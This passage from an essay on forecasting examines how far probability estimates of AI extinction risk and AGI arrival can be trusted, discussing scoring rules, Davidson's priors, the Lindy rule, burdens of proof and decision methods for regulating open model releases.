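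Deductive estimates need a theory, which exists for asteroid impacts. Astronomers can use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI assumes that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is far less secure, and it gives no basis for estimating the chance of losing control of AI.

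Even plentiful data may not help much in estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. For example, titotal took the curve of deaths per attack from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extended it to the whole human race, and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data covered about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation covered another seven, so a slight downward bend in the curve would have made the estimate at least a thousand times smaller.

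What remains is judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Hadshar, its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of deliberation between June and October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor give these results:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
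| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper-quartile estimate is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. The participants' written reasons contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI might turn out badly, only speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

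How someone asks the question can matter even more. titotal describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 American college graduates whose median estimate of the same risk was 2%. When the institute asked for a "1-in-X" chance, after giving examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. Experts who have thought about the subject for years may be harder to sway, but the result is a good reason to ignore polls of the public on this question.

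### How long it takes to catch an overestimate

A forecaster who can't explain her probability estimate might still ask people to trust it because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because skill at predicting elections doesn't carry over to predicting alien landings. They add that even a large general record wouldn't reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

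Their thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

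The Brier score uses the squared error. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If G's floor is $\epsilon$, F's average advantage per forecast is approximately

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\ \text{(logarithmic)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\epsilon^3}{3}\ \text{(Brier)}.$$

With a floor of 1%, these come to 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Luck varies the scores far more than that, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1 per forecast. The number of forecasts needed to see a difference through such noise grows with one over the square of the difference, so it is of the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ for the logarithmic score and $1/\epsilon^6$ for the Brier score. That means about a hundred million forecasts by the first score and a trillion by the second. (Keeping the constants they leave out gives roughly two billion and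 two trillion.)

These numbers are so large only because F and G forecast different events. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, so most of the luck cancels. F and G would then get identical scores on every event with a probability above 1%, and about 100,000 shared questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events below 1%, and the rest would not help to tell F and G apart. A tester who suspects that many of the events G puts at 1% really have a one-in-a-million chance could use fewer questions by asking only about very rare events. If G gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and was right, the chance that none of them would happen is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

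So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimates of small risks undetectable. But their example of the aliens still holds, because nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction through AI. Someone well calibrated on rare diseases and dam failures might be badly wrong about AI.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards, because the logarithmic score infinitely penalises anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks that one in a million and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure. She gets the best expected score by reporting their average, about 0.5%, even though she thinks there is a 50% chance that the right figure is 5,000 times smaller. That average is the correct number for calculating an expected loss, and it misleads only readers who take it for the most plausible value.

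If policymakers must use one group's figures, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters'. But the superforecasters' predictions were less accurate than the experts' on the four AI tests from the same tournament whose results are now known. This removes much of the case for preferring the superforecasters. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, because success at predicting familiar kinds of events doesn't qualify anyone to predict unprecedented ones.

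### Numbers, words and burdens of proof

Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities in policy. She argued that officials will hear claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Numbers also show how someone would respond to news. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. After an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic moves to one in a thousand and the worrier to only 10.2%, because the worrier already expected something like it.

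The numbers Hickman gives the sceptic in this example are inconsistent. She gives the attack a 1% chance beforehand, and 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times her stated risk of one in a million. But this rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Stating a probability doesn't always make a forecast clearer, either. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people who put it at about 0.015% or less. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

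Hickman's best evidence is the Metaculus forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The probability of an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is one success, chosen after the outcome was known, but it shows a crowd combining conflicting reports into a figure that an official could have used. However, invasions have many precedents, and this question was settled in weeks rather than decades.

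An article on Lawfare makes the simpler reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that expert estimates of extinction risk, though only best guesses, come from the people who know the technology, and that policymakers should not ignore them just because they are uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that their colleagues then reinforce this belief.

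A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, they can say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. They say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, and they don't discuss why people might underestimate the risk. The burden of proof is a respectable political principle about who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is. Their claim that restrictions would raise the risk needs the same support as anyone else's claim about it. They also say that governments should choose policies that would help across a range of risk estimates.

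### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's fallacy

Tyler Cowen takes a more sweeping position, radical agnosticism, in his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do and nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, so every specific scenario, including extinction, is "pretty unlikely". He also thinks that destruction is easier to describe than how a changed world would function, so people who reason about the far future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

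Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy of the title runs from "we have no idea what will happen" straight to "it'll be fine". He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The situation would be as uncertain as any could be, but nobody would find that reassuring. He then goes through what Cowen might mean:

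- Perhaps few things ever threaten humanity, so the base rate is low. Of a hundred major inventions, none has killed everyone, which gives about 0%. But Alexander can also count about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which gives about 100%. (Fossils don't show that each successor wiped out the one before, but he needs the example only to show that a rival class is available.)
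- Perhaps extinction is just one scenario among a hundred, and so has a 1% chance. But anyone can lower that figure by inventing more scenarios. And if twenty separate routes to extinction each have a 1% chance, and only one of them can happen, the total is 20%.
- Perhaps a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it. But doctors who said early in 2020 that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people had no evidence that it couldn't.

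Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, to say 50%, runs into the difficulty that he raises about counting scenarios. Someone who divides the future into "extinct" and "not extinct" gets one half, while someone who divides it into "extinct", "much worse off" and "fine" gets one third. titotal describes a related mistake. A man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. (Alexander doesn't apply his rule to AI. He puts the chance of extinction at 33%, which he says comes from long thought about the question.)

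He is also somewhat unfair to Cowen, who never says that everything will be fine. Cowen expects great upheavals, supports research on making AI safe and has paid for some of it. He argues for going ahead on the grounds that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are isn't an option. A critic can dispute that, but it isn't the fallacy. Cowen is inconsistent elsewhere in the essay, where he predicts that the good effects of the coming change will considerably outweigh the bad, even though he says nobody is good at forecasting the longer-term effects of a radical technology.

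### What Narayanan and Kapoor now predict

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made forecasts themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a future in which AI spreads slowly, as electricity did. They call it the median outcome and say that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. But calling it the median already implies that faster and slower change are equally likely.

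*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that technical capabilities are more predictable than social effects. It expects 2027 to look much like 2025 and declines to describe 2035 or 2045, arguing that such scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence. It calls even the social effects of existing AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess". It favours putting the effort into measuring the present, since people already disagree about something as observable as how fast AI is spreading.

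Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of people with simple automated tools. They think such teams already extract nearly all the available information, and that extra computation adds little, unlike in chess. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander objects that people didn't evolve to do well in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim is about people with training and tools, not human biology.

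Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists this prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. That seems premature, because even if AI has matched superforecasters, which is disputed, it has not outperformed them. Unlike a forecast of extinction, this disagreement can be settled within a few years by running more contests.

### How far the objection carries over to other AI forecasts

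If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts or collect on bets. To try to get round such problems, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The method worked as well as ordinary scoring in tests such as predicting the effects of Covid policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when evidence is scarce, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to copy the medians from the last tournament. Forecasters would then agree more even though they had learned nothing new.

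These objections largely do not apply to forecasts of AI capabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. Such forecasts can draw on past measurements and resolve within months or a few years. For example, *Hurtling through 2026* checks its author's forecasts for 2026 midway through the year. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, with several AI systems earning perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, while progress in logistics and video was roughly on track.

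The probabilities in such forecasts are also rarely tiny, so mistakes are much easier to detect. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 20% for each of the same questions, and 20% is right, the second has a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score after about fifty independent questions.

The harder problem is deciding what to ask. Metaculus forecast a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A more meaningful question can be impossible to resolve. *Hurtling through 2026* had asked whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By July, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough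 to write the paper.

Forecasts of social transformation are easier to score than forecasts of extinction but harder than forecasts of test scores. People will still be around to score them, but perhaps only after decades, and there is only one transformation to score. However, a forecaster can also predict what should happen along the way. Suppose one person expects transformative AI by 2040 and gives a 60% chance that half of American firms will use AI by 2030, while another expects no transformation and gives a 30% chance. If half of firms do use AI by then, the odds shift by a factor of 2 towards the first person's view. If they don't, the odds shift by a factor of 1.75 towards the second's. Four unrelated questions like this, all resolved as the first person thought likelier, would shift the odds towards her view by a factor of 16.

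In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative questions about AI risk by asking experts to build simplified networks of events that would change their estimates. The questions are usually related, since a single recession could slow adoption, hiring and investment together. And if two people with different long-run forecasts expect the same adoption figures until 2035, no adoption survey before then can show whose forecast is better.

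## How much to discount an explicit forecast, and how to act on the result

Someone who distrusts a forecast of AGI still has to decide what to believe instead. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and a reader thinks the model could easily be wrong. To decide whether her own estimate should be 45%, 20% or 2%, she needs to judge how far she trusts the model and what she would believe without it.

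### Mixing a model with a fallback

Let $w$ be the probability that the model is sound, $M$ its forecast, and $F$ the probability she would give if she learned that the model was worthless. Her combined probability is

$$P = wM+(1-w)F.$$

For the fallback $F$, she could use Laplace's rule of succession, counting each of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop as a failed attempt. The rule gives a chance of 4/75, or about 5.3%, that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. The table combines this fallback with a model that gives 50% and with one that gives 1%.

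| Trust in the model ($w$) | Model gives 50% | Model gives 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 4.5% |

A reader who thinks the first model is probably worthless, and gives its 50% forecast a weight of only 0.2, still ends up with 14%, nearly three times the 5% fallback. To get below 10%, she would have to give it a weight of about 0.1 or less. Dismissing a 50% forecast takes very strong distrust, and critics who list a model's faults seldom say whether those faults justify that much distrust.

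Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 is also relying on a model, even if it is only an impression that current methods lack something essential. If that impression has a 50% chance of being wrong, she should raise her forecast to about 3%.

Discounting a forecast can change its median much more than its near-term probabilities. Suppose the first model also gives a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2038. Laplace's rule gives 14% by then, so weighting the two equally gives 52%. This moves the median from 2030 to about 2038, but leaves a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. Someone who hears only the new median could easily think they have eight more years to prepare.

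The formula oversimplifies doubt about a model, because a model can be partly right. It can also lead to double counting. Lifland's own median date for a superhuman coder was later than his old model's because he had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model. A reader who discounts his personal forecast for the same mistakes counts them twice.

Readers have to use their own judgement to decide how much weight to give a model's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. They conclude that any forecast that allows for this is partly a guess. They are right, but a reader who refuses to choose a weight must either use the model's figure unchanged or ignore it, which amounts to choosing a weight of 1 or 0.

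### Changing the weight

A forecaster can revise $w$ whenever the model and a rival disagree about something that events will settle sooner. Suppose she starts with $w=0.2$. The model gave a 60% chance that the leading AI companies' combined revenue would double within a year, and the rival gave 20%. If revenue does double, Bayes' rule gives a new weight of

$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.2}=\frac{0.12}{0.28}\approx0.43.$$

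If revenue doubles and $M$ and $F$ stay the same, her forecast for AGI by 2030 rises from 14% to 24%. If revenue doesn't double, the weight falls to 0.11 and her forecast falls to 10%.

Laplace's rule can't be the rival forecast in such a test, because it counts only years without AGI and gives no probability for revenue or test scores. The sceptic has to provide a forecast of her own, for example that customers will lose interest or that progress will slow next year. If she won't, no result short of AGI can count for or against her view.

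A model can also lose trust because events moved faster than it predicted. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model assigned a probability below 4% to the pace of progress that the group later thought it had seen. If a rival model had assigned that pace 20%, someone who started with equal weights should have cut the first model's weight from 0.5 to about 0.17. But the rival would have gained weight because it predicted faster progress, so it would probably predict earlier dates too. Moving the lost weight to Laplace's rule instead would push the forecast later, even though the evidence supports an earlier one.

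### Davidson's priors

The fallback is also open to dispute. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, began with Laplace's rule, which gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, and then explained why this was too high. (He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.) Before any research has taken place, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have started with such high probabilities. Because the rule starts so high, its estimate is still too high after 64 years of failure.

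Davidson lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first attempt. If that chance is $1/N$ and $n$ attempts have failed, the probability of success within the next $k$ attempts, with the setting he uses for most of his calculations, is

$$\frac{k}{N+n+k-1}.$$

Setting $N=2$ gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice is $N=300$, which gives even odds of success within the first 299 years of trying. With that choice, the chance of AGI within four years, after 70 years of failure, is 1.1%, about a fifth of the chance under Laplace's rule.

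Davidson chose 300 by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples of those took a median of 75 years. That alone would suggest $N=76$, but the examples include only completed projects, and he also thought AGI would require an unusual number of separate breakthroughs. He called all his arguments for the figure fairly weak, and said a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

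A second choice is what counts as an attempt. Davidson tried three units, with these central estimates for AGI by 2036:

| One attempt is | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A 1% increase in all the researcher-years spent on AI so far | 8% |
| A 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system | 15% |

The second figure is higher than the first because AI research has been growing unusually fast. Davidson put its growth at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contains more attempts than it would in a typical field. Computation has grown faster still. (The last figure is also higher because he gave half the weight to a much later starting date, on the theory that nobody could have built AGI before computers approached the power of a brain.)

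For the computation estimate, he had to forecast how much developers would spend. He assumed that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036 in his cautious case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so developers passed the cautious figure 13 years early. A fallback meant to avoid trusting trends can therefore still depend on one, in this case the trend in spending.

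To combine the units, Davidson gave each 30% of the initial weight and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updated the weights by Bayes' rule, since a version that had assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020 deserved less trust when AGI didn't arrive. He got 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1–18%. The past failures changed his more cautious versions very little. For example, if someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise used $N=300$, 64 years without success would have raised the 20% only to 23%. A person who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 must therefore have expected from the beginning that it would take centuries, or be relying on other evidence.

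A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong summary, called the method useless, objecting that nobody can say what the "first trial" of building AGI was, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson defends the formula as a way of spreading belief over how much effort AGI might take, from a few decades' worth to thousands of years' worth, which doesn't require anyone to believe in separate attempts. This answers the charge that the model of research is unrealistic, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to spread their belief.

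The choice matters more for some forecasts than for others. The table gives the model and the fallback equal weight. It also includes a critic who counts every year since farming began, about 12,000 years ago, as a failed attempt.

| Fallback | By itself | Mixed with a model that gives 50% | Mixed with a model that gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 5.3% | 28% | 3.2% |
| Davidson's calendar years, $N=300$ | 1.1% | 26% | 1.0% |
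| Laplace's rule from the first farms | 0.03% | 25% | 0.5% |

The result for the 50% model hardly changes with the choice of fallback, even though the fallbacks differ by a factor of more than 150. For the 1% model, that choice determines whether distrust raises the forecast, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. So debate about a high forecast should focus mainly on $w$, and debate about a low one should focus on $F$.

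All three fallbacks leave out how capable today's systems are. Davidson thought in 2021 that this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were then far from AGI. A reader who stops trusting one model should base her estimate on her remaining evidence, which may give a figure well above or below any in the table.

### The Lindy rule

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recommends a different default for trends that nobody understands. Under Lindy's Law, as he calls it, a process will continue for about as long as it already has. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption within the hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, but it would seem quite likely if the sign said ten minutes ago.

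The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the formula behind the rule in 1993. If something has lasted for a time $t$, the probability that it lasts at least another $Yt$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+Y}.$$

Alexander dates rapid progress in AI from 2019, so the trend is seven years old. Two more years is $Y=2/7$, which gives a 78% chance that the trend lasts that long and a 22% chance that it ends sooner. (He says that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven is the median. The formula's average is infinite.)

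How much to discount a forecast depends on when the trend began, which is hard to settle. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists, for another purpose, the discoveries that led to modern language models, and any of them could count as the start of the current trend.

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 11% |
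| The transformer, the design behind language models (2017) | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's starting date (2019) | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 33% |
| Models that reason step by step (2024) | 2 years | 50% |

METR's measurements give some reason to choose the last row, since time horizons have grown faster since 2024. If that trend ends, growth could return to its earlier, slower rate, which would still be rapid progress, or it could accelerate further. Alexander's geyser argument is about when a trend will change shape, so a 50% chance of change doesn't imply a 50% chance that AI stops improving.

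The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the usual justification for the formula fails. Gott argued that an observer has no reason to think she is seeing something at a special moment in its life, so she is equally likely to be at any point in it, and half of all things in progress have passed the middle of their lives. This is correct for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is. Once she learns its age, she should start from what she already believed about how long such things last, rule out lifespans shorter than that age, and predict from the rest. If she knows a film lasts two hours and walks in ten minutes after it started, she should expect 110 more minutes, not ten.

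In a baseball example from Caves, the Chicago White Sox hadn't won the World Series since 1917, and in 1996 Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning one by 2005. Assuming only that each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year gives 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One win can't show which estimate was better, but the second was based on relevant knowledge, the number of clubs, that Gott's formula leaves out.

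Caves says people should use the formula only for something with no identifiable time scale. AI progress has several, such as how long a data centre takes to build and how many more times developers can multiply their spending before they run out of money. Alexander would largely agree, since he recommends the rule only when the forecaster can't model the process, and he reports that people who do model it expect growth to continue for a few more years.

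Laplace's rule is nearly the same as Gott's formula. After 70 years without AGI, Gott's formula gives a 5.4% chance that AGI arrives within four years, and Laplace's rule gives 5.3%. One forecaster has applied the formula to the absence of AGI and the other to the growth of AI. If growth at the present rate would produce AGI at the end of 2030, the seven-year-old trend has a 64% chance of lasting long enough, and the two-year-old trend has a 33% chance. The same formula thus gives 5%, 33% or 64%, depending on which period or trend the forecaster applies it to and when they think that period or trend began.

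### Who has to prove what

People often try to settle such disputes by assigning the burden of proof to the other side. Fisher and Severini place it on those who expect a transformation, and add that anyone who calls the transformation inevitable must be absolutely sure of every assumption behind it. Alexander places it on those who say the trend will stop short of some alarming level. He asks those who have a model of AI progress how they projected data centres and better algorithms, and where earlier models went wrong. If they have no model, he asks why they don't use the Lindy rule.

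In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to quantify the burden of proof. He suggests that when people call a claim too wild to believe, they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look improbable. For example, a founder who says her company will be the next Google may have good arguments, but millions of other companies didn't become Google. The comparison supplies a prior, and the burden depends on how much evidence it takes to move from that prior to the claim.

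Karnofsky was defending a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He considers four comparisons:

- **Centuries.** He also gave a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history, and most centuries obviously can't be. Even after allowing for how recently civilisation began and how long it may last, he gets a prior of about 1 in 1,000, so he admits that a burden remains. He thinks the unusual growth of the last few centuries makes it lighter. This comparison bears mainly on the grander claim, since transformative AI could arrive in a century that wasn't the most important.
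- **Past attempts.** Davidson's priors give 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.
- **Economic growth.** The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might require 30% or more. But growth accelerated over the longer run of history, and one extrapolation of that acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The extrapolation's author warned that the model couldn't fully account for the industrial revolution, and advised reading it loosely.
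- **Past hype.** AI researchers were too optimistic between 1956 and 1973, but Karnofsky cites a review that found few experts predicting human-level AI in the medium term after that.

Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof isn't enormous, though slow recent growth makes him more sceptical of dates up to 2036. Under Bayes' rule, moving from Davidson's 13% by 2060 to Karnofsky's 50% requires evidence about AI that is about seven times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Good evidence can easily be that strong. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires a factor of more than 170, which is much harder to reach. Karnofsky discloses that Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, produced the analyses behind the last three comparisons, so they aren't independent support for his view.

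He also objects to rules that reject every claim of a certain kind. If a technological revolution does come, a rule such as "never believe that your own time is special" would lead everyone living just before it to the wrong conclusion. But the same rule would protect many more people from false alarms, so the objection shows only that the prior shouldn't be zero.

Courts use the burden of proof to decide cases when the evidence is balanced, because a judge has to rule for somebody. A forecaster can give a probability such as 28% instead, and assigning the burden of proof doesn't help her set $w$ or $F$. Governments are in the judge's position, because they have to either permit something or forbid it.

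### A decision about open releases

A government might have to decide whether developers may publish the weights of their most capable models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Researchers and small companies benefit from published weights, but criminals might too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite restrictions on these releases as an example of a policy that needs a public justification, because the restrictions place a heavy burden on people who rely on open models.

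Suppose the government could allow immediate release, delay it for six months while software companies fix the weaknesses the model can find, or ban it. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, including both the damage and the policy itself.

| Policy | If criminals would misuse the model | If they wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 0 |
| Delay | 52 | 2 |
| Ban | 28 | 8 |

If $p$ is the probability of misuse, the expected costs are $100p$ for allowing release, $2+50p$ for delaying it and $8+20p$ for banning it. Allowing release has the lowest expected cost when $p$ is below 4%, delaying it when $p$ is between 4% and 20%, and banning it when $p$ is above 20%.

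Now suppose a risk model's estimate of $p$ is 16% and the fallback is 2%. Giving the model a weight of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 produces combined estimates of 13%, 9% or 4.8%, all of which support the delay. Only someone who gave the model a weight below about 0.14 would prefer immediate release. Two officials can therefore disagree strongly about a forecast and still agree about what to do, so it makes sense to find the threshold at which the decision changes before arguing about the exact probability.

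This calculation needs probabilities, however, and many critics doubt that anyone can supply them for an unprecedented event. There are other ways to decide.

### Testing policies against many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems in which the experts can't agree on a model or on the odds. It reverses the usual order by starting with the policies and asking what would make each one fail:

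1. Planners list the policies, the things nobody knows and the results they care about.
2. A computer works out how each policy performs in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. The planners look for the conditions under which a promising policy does badly.
4. They change the policy to deal with those conditions, often by choosing a warning sign that would tell them to switch, and then test it again.

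They usually want a policy that does tolerably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between what a policy costs in some future and what the best policy would have cost there. In the misuse column above, the ban is best at 28, so allowing release has a regret of 72 and delay has a regret of 24. If criminals wouldn't misuse the model, the regrets are 0 for allowing release, 2 for delay and 8 for the ban. The ban's worst regret is therefore 8, the lowest of the three, so a planner minimising the worst regret would choose it.

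But Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if only a few companies hold the best models, everyone else depends on them for defence, and those two futures leave this out. Suppose that in a third future a serious attack comes from elsewhere and defenders need the model to stop it. The loss there is 0 for allowing release, 10 for delay and 90 for a ban. The worst regret across all three futures is now 90 for a ban, 72 for allowing release and 24 for delay, so the planner would choose delay.

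Adding one future was enough to overturn the recommendation of a ban, and nobody had to say how likely that future was. The method can expose a danger that a single forecast would hide, but it misses any future that nobody thinks of and can give too much weight to a far-fetched one. Planners who leave out absurd futures are still making a rough judgement of probability.

### Small reforms and resilience

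Karl Popper's answer to an unpredictable future was piecemeal reform. A government changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what it expected and corrects its mistakes before going on. It can do this without a forecast for 2050.

A piecemeal reformer might delay the release of only those models that show unusual skill at breaking into computers, and review the rule after a year. This works well if the government can undo its mistakes. It can repeal a delay but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the method favours restricting first and relaxing later. But people who like small reforms are often wary of new restrictions, and they could reply that restrictions are also hard to undo, because officials and established companies may come to depend on them.

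In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to limits on who can have powerful AI. Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the harm turns out to be. Their measures include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI. For the decision about weights, this means allowing release and spending money on repairing software. The spending helps even if the dangerous model comes from a foreign developer or a thief, whom a national ban wouldn't stop.

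They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay reasonably asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. Repairing software clearly helps if the risk is negligible, but if the risk is high, it helps only if defenders can work faster than attackers. If they can't, a delay would give defenders time, so repair and delay go well together.

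### When waiting is costly

Both piecemeal reform and resilience rely on learning from experience, which takes time. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a law takes two years to pass and enforce. If a government starts work when it first sees a problem, the ability will be 64 times greater by the time the law is in force. If the ability instead doubles every four years, it will grow by only about 40% in those two years. The argument for early precaution is therefore strongest when change is fast, institutions are slow and the damage is permanent.

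Waiting also has value because the government learns more before it commits itself. In the example of the weights, six months of testing might show that the model is harmless, and the government could then allow release at a cost of $2 billion. If it allows release immediately and later learns that the model is dangerous, it will be too late to act. The precautionary choice here is to delay an irreversible release, which needn't mean banning it permanently. A permanent ban may also do lasting damage, for instance if a researcher who needed the weights never develops a treatment.

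Precaution goes wrong when the possible loss is so large that no probability seems small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes any chance of God's existence reason enough to believe. If extinction also prevents trillions of future lives, even a one-in-a-billion risk could outweigh every ordinary concern. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* finds that, after allowing for how hard the distant future is to influence, the case for working on it looks strong if people simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible assumptions, that case also depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits.

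The decision about the weights doesn't have this problem, because the case for a delay needed a 4% chance of a large but ordinary loss. A 14% or 28% chance of AGI by 2030 doesn't have it either. A government could dismiss every argument that relies on one-in-a-billion risks and still have good reason to prepare for AGI.

A legislature could also pass a law now that takes effect only if a model reaches a stated level in tests. A sceptic who expects no model to reach that level should expect the law to impose very little burden, while someone who expects rapid progress gets a rule that is ready in time. The two can therefore support the same law without agreeing on when models will reach that level. They would still have to choose a test that remains informative as models improve. METR's time-horizon tasks, for example, became too easy for the best models within about a year of the first results.
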